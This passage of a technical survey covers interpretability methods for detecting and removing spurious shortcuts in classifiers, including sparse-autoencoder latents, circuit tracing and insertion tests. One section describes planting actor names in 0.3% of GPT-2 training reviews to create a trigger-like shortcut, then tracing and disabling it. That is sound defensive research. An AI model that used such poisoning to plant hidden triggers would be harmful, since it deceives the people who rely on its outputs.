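| One large SAE | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Eight with different starting weights | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Eight in sequence | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

Training in sequence gave the best score for every pair, but even 0.066 is very small. With the accuracies from the example, it would mean a rise from 0.60 to 0.62. The SAEs with different starting weights probably did worst because they contained many similar gender latents, so removing 20 left others in place. These scores show that an SAE can have latents related to gender without isolating gender in a small number of them, but Pythia-70M is a very small model, and SAEs may perform differently on larger ones.

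### Pruning spurious latents

If some latents encode artefacts, removing them should also help a classifier generalise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as part of a larger comparison between ordinary probes and probes trained on SAE latents. They used 113 text classification tasks and also tested probes on data that differed from the training data, such as translated text.

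The SAE probes generalised badly to such data, possibly because they relied on spurious latents. The researchers tried to remove these latents on three tasks. They took the eight latents whose activations differed most between the two classes, had one language model describe what each responded to, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then kept only the highest-ranked latents.

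One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French ones. The top latent responded to mentions of living rooms, while the bottom one seemed to respond to scientific equipment. Using one latent instead of eight raised the AUC on the French data by only 0.024. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the gain was 0.052. A third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, seemed to need all eight latents.

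These gains were much smaller than the loss of accuracy on the new data, so spurious latents were not the main problem. The latent for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description sounded valid, but the latent detected an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. Removing every latent with a suspicious description may therefore leave others that fail just as badly.

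The SAE probes did little better in other settings. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods slightly lowered average performance even in the standard setting, with enough balanced data. Someone who already has labels for an artefact is usually better off using them to fit a direction.

### Latents that exposed faults in datasets

Latents were more useful for finding problems that Kantamneni and colleagues had not been looking for. One task was to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Finding this artefact required labels for the task but not for the punctuation.

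Another latent exposed faulty labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but contained clear errors. The researchers asked three large language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the label in 25% of cases. People who checked a sample for CoLA's creators disagreed with only 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% probably comes from mistakes by the language models. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the language models much more often than an ordinary probe did.

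However, ordinary probes could also reveal both problems. The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate human from AI text, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and found that its output, too, was highest on punctuation. In CoLA, most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that an ordinary probe marked as ungrammatical were ungrammatical.

SAEs still have practical advantages for this kind of search. A probe combines everything that helps with the task into one direction, so a strong artefact can hide a weaker one. An SAE gives separate latents, and researchers can look up existing descriptions of the latents for some language models. These descriptions can be wrong, though: one latent separated Italian places from others with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". As with neurons, someone has to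 check the inputs that activate the latent.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

Training an SAE twice on the same data can give different latents, because the starting weights are random. An apparent artefact latent might then be an accident of one run. Gadgil and colleagues measured this by training each kind of dictionary five times. For every latent, they found the most similar direction in any of the other runs, and they averaged the cosine similarities:

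$$\text{stability} = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{s',\,j}\ d_i\cdot d_j^{(s')}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $d_j^{(s')}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in another run $s'$, and $m$ is the number of latents in a dictionary. A value of 1 would mean that every latent had an exact match. The table covers three language models, including the one-layer GELU-1L.

| Dictionary | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
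|---|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.372 | 0.204 | 0.268 |
| Eight with different starting weights | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.633 |
| Eight in sequence | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.583 |

For Gemma-2-2B, a similarity of 0.268 corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees, which means many latents in the large SAE had no close counterpart in the other runs. The combined dictionaries had the same number of latents but were much more stable. One reason may be that smaller SAEs tend to learn broader concepts, which are easier to find again, while a large SAE also learns many specific ones.

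Using different starting weights gave the most stable dictionary but the lowest scores for removing gender. Stability is evidence that training finds a direction repeatedly, but not that the direction corresponds to one concept. The measure is also an average, so it is weak evidence about any particular latent. A researcher who finds a latent for rulers can train a few more SAEs and check whether a similar latent appears each time.

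### False discoveries

Searching a large dictionary also produces matches by chance. If none of a dictionary's 49,152 latents were related to an artefact, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would still flag about 490. The rule Joseph and colleagues used has no fixed false-positive rate. With a threshold close to zero, it could select about half of the unrelated active latents, since chance differences are as likely to be positive as negative. Choosing the threshold on validation images and comparing the results with those from random latents helps, but these steps test the selected set as a whole and don't identify which latents belong in it.

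A convincing description of a latent is also weak evidence. Karvonen's group trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. They then measured how well a language model could describe the latents and use its descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The trained model scored only slightly higher than the random one, whose latents presumably responded to simple patterns in the text, such as particular words. The removal score distinguished the two models much more clearly, so it is a better check than whether a latent seems easy to interpret.

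The knockoff test, a method from statistics, estimates how many discoveries are false. The analyst creates an artificial copy of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the artefact. The analyst then measures how useful each latent and its copy are for predicting the artefact and subtracts the copy's value to get a difference $W_j$. If a latent is unrelated to the artefact, its copy is as likely to win as to lose. The number of copies that win by a large margin therefore estimates the number of latents that do so by chance:

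$$\text{estimated false share} = \frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}$$

The 1 in the numerator makes the estimate slightly conservative. Suppose 40 latents beat their copies by at least $t$, and 3 copies beat their latents by the same margin. The estimated share of false discoveries is then (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The analyst lowers $t$ as far as possible while keeping the estimated share below a chosen limit.

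Good copies of SAE latents are difficult to make, because most latents are zero on most inputs and many are near-duplicates of each other. If two latents both encode rulers, neither adds much information once the analyst knows the other, so the test may miss both. The test also needs labels for the artefact, and it only controls errors about which latents are associated with the artefact, not about which latents the network uses.

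## Tracing the circuit that carries an artefact

Researchers can locate an artefact within one layer by finding a neuron, direction or latent that encodes it. To follow the artefact from the input to the decision, they look for a circuit.

Most of this work uses transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP blocks process each token's stream separately. Both add their output to the stream, where any later component can read it, so information can take a very large number of routes through the network.

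### Activation patching

Activation patching starts from two inputs that differ only in the artefact, such as the same lesion with and without a band-aid. The researcher runs the network on both and stores the activations, then reruns it on one input, replacing one component's activation with its value from the other input. If the component carries information about the band-aid, the output should move towards the result for the other input.

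Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the size of this change, the component's indirect effect, as

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the input the network runs on, which may contain artefacts despite its name, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the component's activation on the other input. The do-expression means the researcher sets the activation by hand. The metric $m$ is a number computed from the output, such as the score for "benign" minus the score for "malignant".

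Which components appear to belong to the circuit depends on the metric. Suppose replacing a band-aid detector's activation lowers the difference between the two scores from 8 to 5. The probability of "benign" falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, so a metric based on probability would make the detector look unimportant. A metric can also be too broad, such as accuracy on the biased training data. Both valid features and artefacts raise that accuracy, so the circuit will contain both.

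The method also needs a suitable pair of inputs. Pasting a band-aid onto a photograph is easy, but text is harder to edit. Changing "she" to "he" in a biography leaves the first name, which can still indicate gender, and a replacement with more tokens shifts the position of every token after it. When no good pair is available, researchers often use ablation instead, which removes everything the component carries, not just the artefact.

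A variant called path patching controls which later components receive the replaced activation. It can therefore distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through another head.

### The gradient approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a network with thousands of latents per layer. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient, which measures how steeply the metric changes with the activation:

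$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations, which is wrong for a saturated unit, whose output has stopped rising.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on an image with a band-aid and 0 on the same image without it. The metric rises by 4 per unit of activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, so $m = 4\min(a, 1)$. Changing the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the metric from 4 to 0. But the gradient at an activation of 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0 × (0 − 3) = 0, and the search misses the neuron.

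A more accurate method, based on integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{\alpha}\nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\Big)(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

With $N = 10$, $\alpha$ takes the values $0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.9$. In the example, four of the ten points lie below an activation of 1, where the gradient is 4, so the average gradient is 1.6. The table also shows the result of starting from the image without the band-aid.

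| Change in activation | True effect | Single gradient | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 0 | −4 | 0 | −4.8 |
| From 0 to 3 | 4 | 12 | 3.6 |

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a language model. Estimates from a single gradient were usually accurate, but they underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where averaging gradients improved them considerably. Averaging takes more compute in deep networks because the method can't process two components in parallel if one feeds into the other, so it has to work through the network in stages.

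### Circuits made of latents

Early circuit research used whole attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons as its units, which are often polysemantic. Marks and colleagues instead use the latents of sparse autoencoders, and treat both the latents and the autoencoder's reconstruction error as parts of the network. Including the error leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but nobody can interpret the part of a circuit that runs through it.

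They estimate the effect of every latent and error term, average it over the dataset and keep those whose effect exceeds a threshold. These are the circuit's nodes. They then score each connection, or edge, from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u\to d) = \nabla_d m\;\nabla_u d\;(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}})$$

The middle term is only the direct effect of $u$ on $d$, with all nodes between them held constant. Suppose the patch raises $u$ by 3, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the metric by 2. The edge's score is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. A second threshold removes weak edges.

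To check how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, the group replaces everything outside it with average values and computes its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged out. The ideal value is 1. The group tested this on choosing between singular and plural verbs, where pairs such as "the teacher" and "the teachers" are easy to construct. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the behaviour with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

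These figures make latents look somewhat better than they are. Each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron can, and removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the models. The group also excluded the first third of each model's layers from the evaluation, because components there respond to particular words that differed between the training and test sentences. The circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, had a faithfulness of only 0.21 on one of these tasks. A small labelled circuit may therefore account for only a minor part of the behaviour.

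### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these circuits to correct a classifier with a method they call SHIFT. The spurious correlation removal score later automated this method. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender predicted the labels equally well.

SHIFT has four steps:

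1. The researcher computes a circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. Because there are no paired biographies, the effect of a latent is the estimated change when its activation becomes zero.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each latent and the words that it promotes, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The researcher sets the irrelevant latents to zero.
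4. The researcher can then retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the edited model.

The circuit for Pythia-70M had 67 latents, and the group judged 55 of them irrelevant. For Gemma-2-2B, they removed 43 of 46 latents. One of the removed latents responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

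The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so a value near 50 means the classifier no longer relies on gender.

| Method | Pythia-70M, profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
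| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
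| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining on biased data doesn't bring the bias back, presumably because the classifier can no longer easily extract gender from the edited model. Retraining matters most for Gemma-2-2B, where removing the latents also damaged information about profession.

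Removing neurons worked much less well, even when the researchers used balanced labels to choose them, because the neurons most involved in gender also helped to predict profession. The researchers also wanted to have people choose neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The concept bottleneck is a stronger alternative. Its classifier uses only a biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "patient" and "tenure". On Gemma-2-2B, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, far above SHIFT's without retraining and only about six points below SHIFT's with retraining. It requires someone to list the valid concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT requires people to recognise invalid ones.

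Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows beforehand what the unwanted signal is. That seems plausible for a latent that promotes "née", but they designed the test around gender and so knew what to expect. An ambiguous latent, such as one for a bluish tint in skin images, would be harder to judge.

### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced an artefact through GPT-2, an older language model that they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put one actor's name (the "Good" actor) in some of the positive training reviews and another's (the "Bad" actor) in some of the negative ones. Each review was about two sentences long, and the names replaced those of actors of the same gender.

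Planting names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews created a strong shortcut. Averaged over four models, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor to 54.3% with the Bad actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the Good actor. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified almost every review that contained the wrong actor. Accuracy on mismatched reviews fell by about four points even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those reviews were in the expected class.

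To find the circuit, the researchers took 200 positive reviews containing the Bad actor and made a copy of each, replacing the actor's name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. They measured the difference between the scores for the two labels and used path patching in two rounds. In the first round, they looked for components that changed this difference directly. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last two layers, which they call label heads, and no MLP block had a significant direct effect. In the second round, they looked for components that acted through the label heads and found mainly MLP blocks, especially the first block.

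This suggests that the early MLP blocks add information about the actor to the residual stream at the name, and the label heads later turn it into evidence for a label at the final token. In GPT-2, a token can receive information only from the tokens before it, so the vector at the name can't reflect anything later in the review. If a label head can extract "negative" from that vector, the model has in effect made a preliminary prediction from the text up to and including the name. The heads pass this prediction to the final token, where the rest of the review is also available and can outweigh it.

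The researchers then inserted only this circuit's activations from the Bad actor into reviews with a random name. On positive reviews, this lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when they inserted the name itself. On negative reviews, it raised accuracy by 11.4 points instead of 16.6. The circuit therefore accounts for 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, and the rest must pass through other parts of the network.

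Eshuijs and colleagues used the label heads to build a method for finding suspicious words, head-based token attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label, then scores each token $i$:

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\text{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

$\mathcal H$ is the set of selected heads, and $A_{T,i}$ is the attention from the final token $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The head transforms its input vector $x_i$ using the matrix $W_{VO}$, and LD measures how strongly the result favours one label over the other. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to a name that favours "negative" by 5, and 5% to the word "enjoyed", which favours "positive" by 4. The name scores 0.4 × 5 = 2, far more than "enjoyed", which scores 0.05 × (−4) = −0.2.

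HTA and LIME, a method that repeatedly changes the input and measures the effect on the output, both distinguished planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it needs only one forward pass. It also found a shortcut in unaltered reviews by giving a high score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10". But its scores show where the label information is stored, which may not be where it came from. For example, if a model collects the meaning of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score.

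Finally, the researchers switched off the selected heads. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.7 → 89.4 | 82.5 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
| Negative | 31.6 → 61.8 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

The average loss of accuracy from the wrong actor fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. The heads therefore seem to matter much more for the planted names than for ordinary sentiment. The Good actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 11 points.

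The most important heads varied with the actors and with how often their names appeared in training, so someone who retrains a model has to search for them again. The circuit involved only a few components when the names were common, and more as they became rarer. Planted artefacts may therefore be easier to trace than real ones that appear only occasionally.

### Circuits from single images

A vision transformer processes hundreds of image patches at once, so tracing attention between all of them produces enormous circuits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) limits the search to latents in the residual stream, connecting each layer directly to the next, and averages each latent over all the patches.

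The search starts at the last layer with the few latents that contribute most to the class score. It then moves back one layer at a time, selecting the latents with the strongest edges to those already in the circuit. The edge score is similar to the one for sparse feature circuits, but it compares each latent with its median value over the dataset, so the method needs no paired image. Because gradients in vision transformers are noisy, the researchers also prune and rescale some of the backward paths.

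They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images and averaged faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. For a standard vision transformer, faithfulness was 64.9% with an earlier way of selecting latents, 74.2% when they selected latents by their edges and 94.1% when they also corrected the gradients. Circuits of neurons reached only 61.4% with both improvements. The evidence for the connections between latents was weaker. Removing a layer's selected latents lowered the activations of later latents in the circuit by 54.5% on average, but the drop was also 35.6% in randomly chosen circuits.

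The researchers then took one image containing a known spurious feature from each of seven ImageNet classes. For each image, they traced a circuit with three latents per layer and looked for the latent that encoded the spurious feature. In the freight car circuit, a "freight car" latent in a late layer received input from latents for containers, wheels and graffiti. Removing the graffiti latent should make the network less likely to label graffiti as a freight car.

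They compared the results with those of SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class. The table gives the spurious score that Neuhaus and colleagues used.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One latent removed per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Removing one latent, which the researchers had found from a single image, achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This suggests that the latents represent something that recurs across the class. But the seven classes may be unusually favourable, since SpuFix helped similar networks much less in the larger test by Neuhaus and colleagues.

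The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of harm to other classes. SpuFix changes only the score of the affected class, but removing a latent can affect every class that uses it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even if the edit made the network fail on every image of one class, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. A researcher would have to check the individual classes that might depend on graffiti. Because the method skips attention, the circuit also doesn't show how information about graffiti on one part of a wagon reaches the rest of the image.

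### Whether circuits recur and are specific

A circuit found on one input is more useful if it also applies to others, and it should be specific to the behaviour being studied. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models of two to four billion parameters on six language tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all the units in the model and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task circuit, $S$, contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit $C_i$ that the task circuit covers:

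$$\text{reuse} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, the researchers set the units in a task's own circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks. A difference near zero means that removing the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit does on average.

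They ran the tests with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and with single neurons inside the MLP blocks. For scoring, they used integrated gradients and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a form of relevance propagation.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
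| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, because different tasks used mostly the same MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, more than 93% of the units found with integrated gradients were MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, and only 26 of them are MLP blocks, so circuits that contain a tenth of the components (about 23), almost all of them MLP blocks, must overlap. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task, but they shared few neurons from one example to the next.

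In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoder latents instead of neurons helped little. The latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary because it covers one model and one set of autoencoders.

The scoring method also strongly affected the result. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. With integrated gradients alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Switching scoring methods may therefore change the circuit more than switching tasks.

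None of the six tasks involved an artefact, and a planted name or a band-aid is a much narrower target than answering science questions. But the results show why researchers also need to check what else removing a circuit affects. If the circuit consists of general-purpose components, removing it may stop the model from relying on the artefact but will also damage its other abilities. Switching off the label heads in GPT-2 hardly changed accuracy on the original reviews, so they pass this check reasonably well. The low consistency of small units suggests that a circuit traced from a single image may not recur in others. A researcher can trace several images with the same artefact and check whether the same latents appear each time.

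### Making the search scale

Circuit searches become expensive as models and dictionaries grow, since even the gradient methods need backward passes through the whole model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose CircuitLasso, which uses only recorded activations. It predicts each layer's latents from those of an earlier layer with sparse linear regression:

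$$\hat A_{ij} = \arg\min_A\ \lVert Z_j - A^\top Z_i\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

$Z_i$ and $Z_j$ contain the latents of the earlier and later layers on many inputs. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, sets most of the weights in $A$ to zero, and the remaining weights become the edges of the circuit. A similar regression connects the latents to the final prediction.

The group tested the method on neurons and other model components in 17 small transformers, most of which had a known circuit that researchers had built in. The method's circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for integrated gradients and 3.61 for single gradients. It took 16 seconds per model, compared with 49 for integrated gradients and 34 for single gradients. Most of its errors were missing edges, so a component absent from such a circuit may still carry the artefact.

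Yin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with professors and nurses. They ranked the latents of a single layer by their weight in the regression, removed those that a person judged to be about gender and retrained the classifier. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The SHIFT results on Gemma-2-2B differ slightly from the original ones.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
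|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Probe on a few latents | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

CircuitLasso matched SHIFT and was much faster. On Gemma-2-9B it took about 2 minutes and SHIFT took almost 18, not counting the time people spent interpreting latents. But this version examined only one layer, so it did not trace a route through the network. On the largest model, the concept bottleneck and the simple probe did just as well. Removing an easily recognised artefact may therefore not require a circuit, although a circuit can still show how the artefact reaches the output.

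Relying on recorded activations is a serious drawback when looking for artefacts, because two latents that often occur together can get an edge even if neither affects the other. In GPT-2, Yin and colleagues found an edge between a latent for hunger and thirst and a later one for words ending in "-self". They attribute it to the two appearing together in sentences. In the biased biographies, gender and profession always occur together, so the regression could connect a latent for "she" to one for nursing even if the first has no effect on the second. The edges are candidates to test by patching, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating their weights as exact causal effects.

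### Distributed circuits and backup paths

These searches all work best when a few components carry the artefact. They therefore suit a name or a band-aid better than a diffuse artefact such as brightness, which may change many neurons slightly. A threshold that removes weak nodes could then remove the whole circuit, even if its nodes have a large combined effect. A lower threshold would keep those nodes, but it would also keep many unrelated ones and leave more latents than a person can label.

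Patching and ablation can also miss a component if another one takes over its function. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score for "negative" when it detects a planted name, and a later head, B, adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 4, which is normally 1. If a researcher switches off A, B adds 4 instead and the score doesn't change. Ordinary patching and the gradient both give A an effect of zero, because B adds one less for each unit that A adds.

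Path patching can reveal A's role. If the researcher replaces A's direct contribution to the output but keeps B at its original value of 1, the score falls from 4 to 1. This identifies A as part of the circuit, but the researcher would still have to switch off both heads to correct the model.

The planted names still had some effect after Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the label heads. Later heads may have compensated, a possibility the researchers mention. The names may also have reached the output through components that the search did not select.

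## Testing whether the model uses what was found

A search can find a neuron that seems to detect rulers, or a direction that matches band-aids, without showing that the network's predictions depend on it. To test this, researchers usually change the input first and measure the effect, which shows whether the network relies on the artefact at all. They then change the neuron or direction inside the network and check which images the change affects.

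### Inserting and removing the artefact

In an insertion test, researchers add the artefact to images from every class and compare the predictions before and after. Pahde and colleagues ran this test on networks whose training data they had altered. They put a black circle on 20% of the melanoma images and a timestamp on 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease, and they brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They also added static noise to one channel in half of the heart recordings from patients with a thickened left ventricle. The false-positive rate below is the share of cases from other classes that the network assigned to the altered class.

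| Data | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with artefact | False positives, clean | False positives, with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (VGG16) | 85% | 25% | 4% | 88% |
| Endoscopy (VGG16) | 97% | 68% | 2% | 39% |
| Chest X-rays (VGG16) | 83% | 52% | 7% | 58% |
| Heart recordings (XResNet50) | 96% | 94% | 0% | 43% |

The last row shows why accuracy alone is not enough. The heart data cover 23 conditions, so a serious error on one barely changes the overall accuracy.

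The false-positive rate also helps to rule out the possibility that an inserted object changes predictions only because it is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar object can disturb a network that never learned to use it, as the pasted patches may have done in the study by Nauta and colleagues. But unfamiliarity alone gives no particular reason to expect predictions to move towards the class that had the artefact in training. A further control is to insert an object of similar size and contrast that never appeared in training.

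A removal test uses images that already contain the artefact, so the artefact's position and appearance are realistic. However, it can miss reliance that an insertion test would find. Suppose an image shows a melanoma with an irregular border and a ruler beside it, and either feature is enough for the model to predict melanoma. Painting out the ruler wouldn't change the prediction, but adding a ruler to an image of a harmless mole would make the model wrongly predict melanoma, so both tests are worth running.

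### A removal test for text

Removing a pattern from a text is harder because the edit must not change the right answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the removal in *UNMASK* for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with similar designs. They trained both on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither.

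A large language model read examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns that might correlate with the answer. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Merging duplicates and discarding faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172. The researchers then selected ten patterns that correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

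The next test used examples where the pattern points to the wrong answer, such as a hypothesis that contains "not" but doesn't contradict the premise. If a model relies on "not", it should predict "contradiction" unusually often for these examples. Both models showed the expected bias for all ten patterns. But sentences with "not" may differ from other sentences in other ways, so the test doesn't establish that the word itself caused the predictions.

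For the final test, a language model rewrote each example to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The pattern's own code confirmed the removal, and a second language model checked the answer. The researchers then measured the change in the probability of the label $y_k$ that goes with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k\mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k\mid x)$$

A pattern counted as exploited if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The table shows six examples. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

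| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Examples tested | Change in BERT, points | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
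| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava report that neither model exploited the pattern with the strongest correlation, and they take this as evidence that correlation in a dataset doesn't guarantee reliance. The general claim is true, but this pattern is a weak example of it, because its effect on BERT was about as large as that of negation and the test covered only 27 examples. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

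The difference between the two models is more convincing. BERT and RoBERTa were tested on the same edits, but three patterns that affected BERT had no significant effect on RoBERTa.

Some edits may have changed the right answer, which could lower the probability a model gives the original answer even if the model uses no shortcut. In a sample of 50 edited MultiNLI examples, a human reviewer judged that five no longer clearly had the original answer, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If the probability fell by 90 points on a tenth of the examples, the average would fall by 9 points, and several of the measured effects are no larger than that. But such edits should have affected RoBERTa too, so they are unlikely to explain the three patterns that only BERT used.

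When several patterns occurred in the same text, the edits removed them together, so $\Delta p$ is at best an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, all ten selected patterns passed this joint test. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

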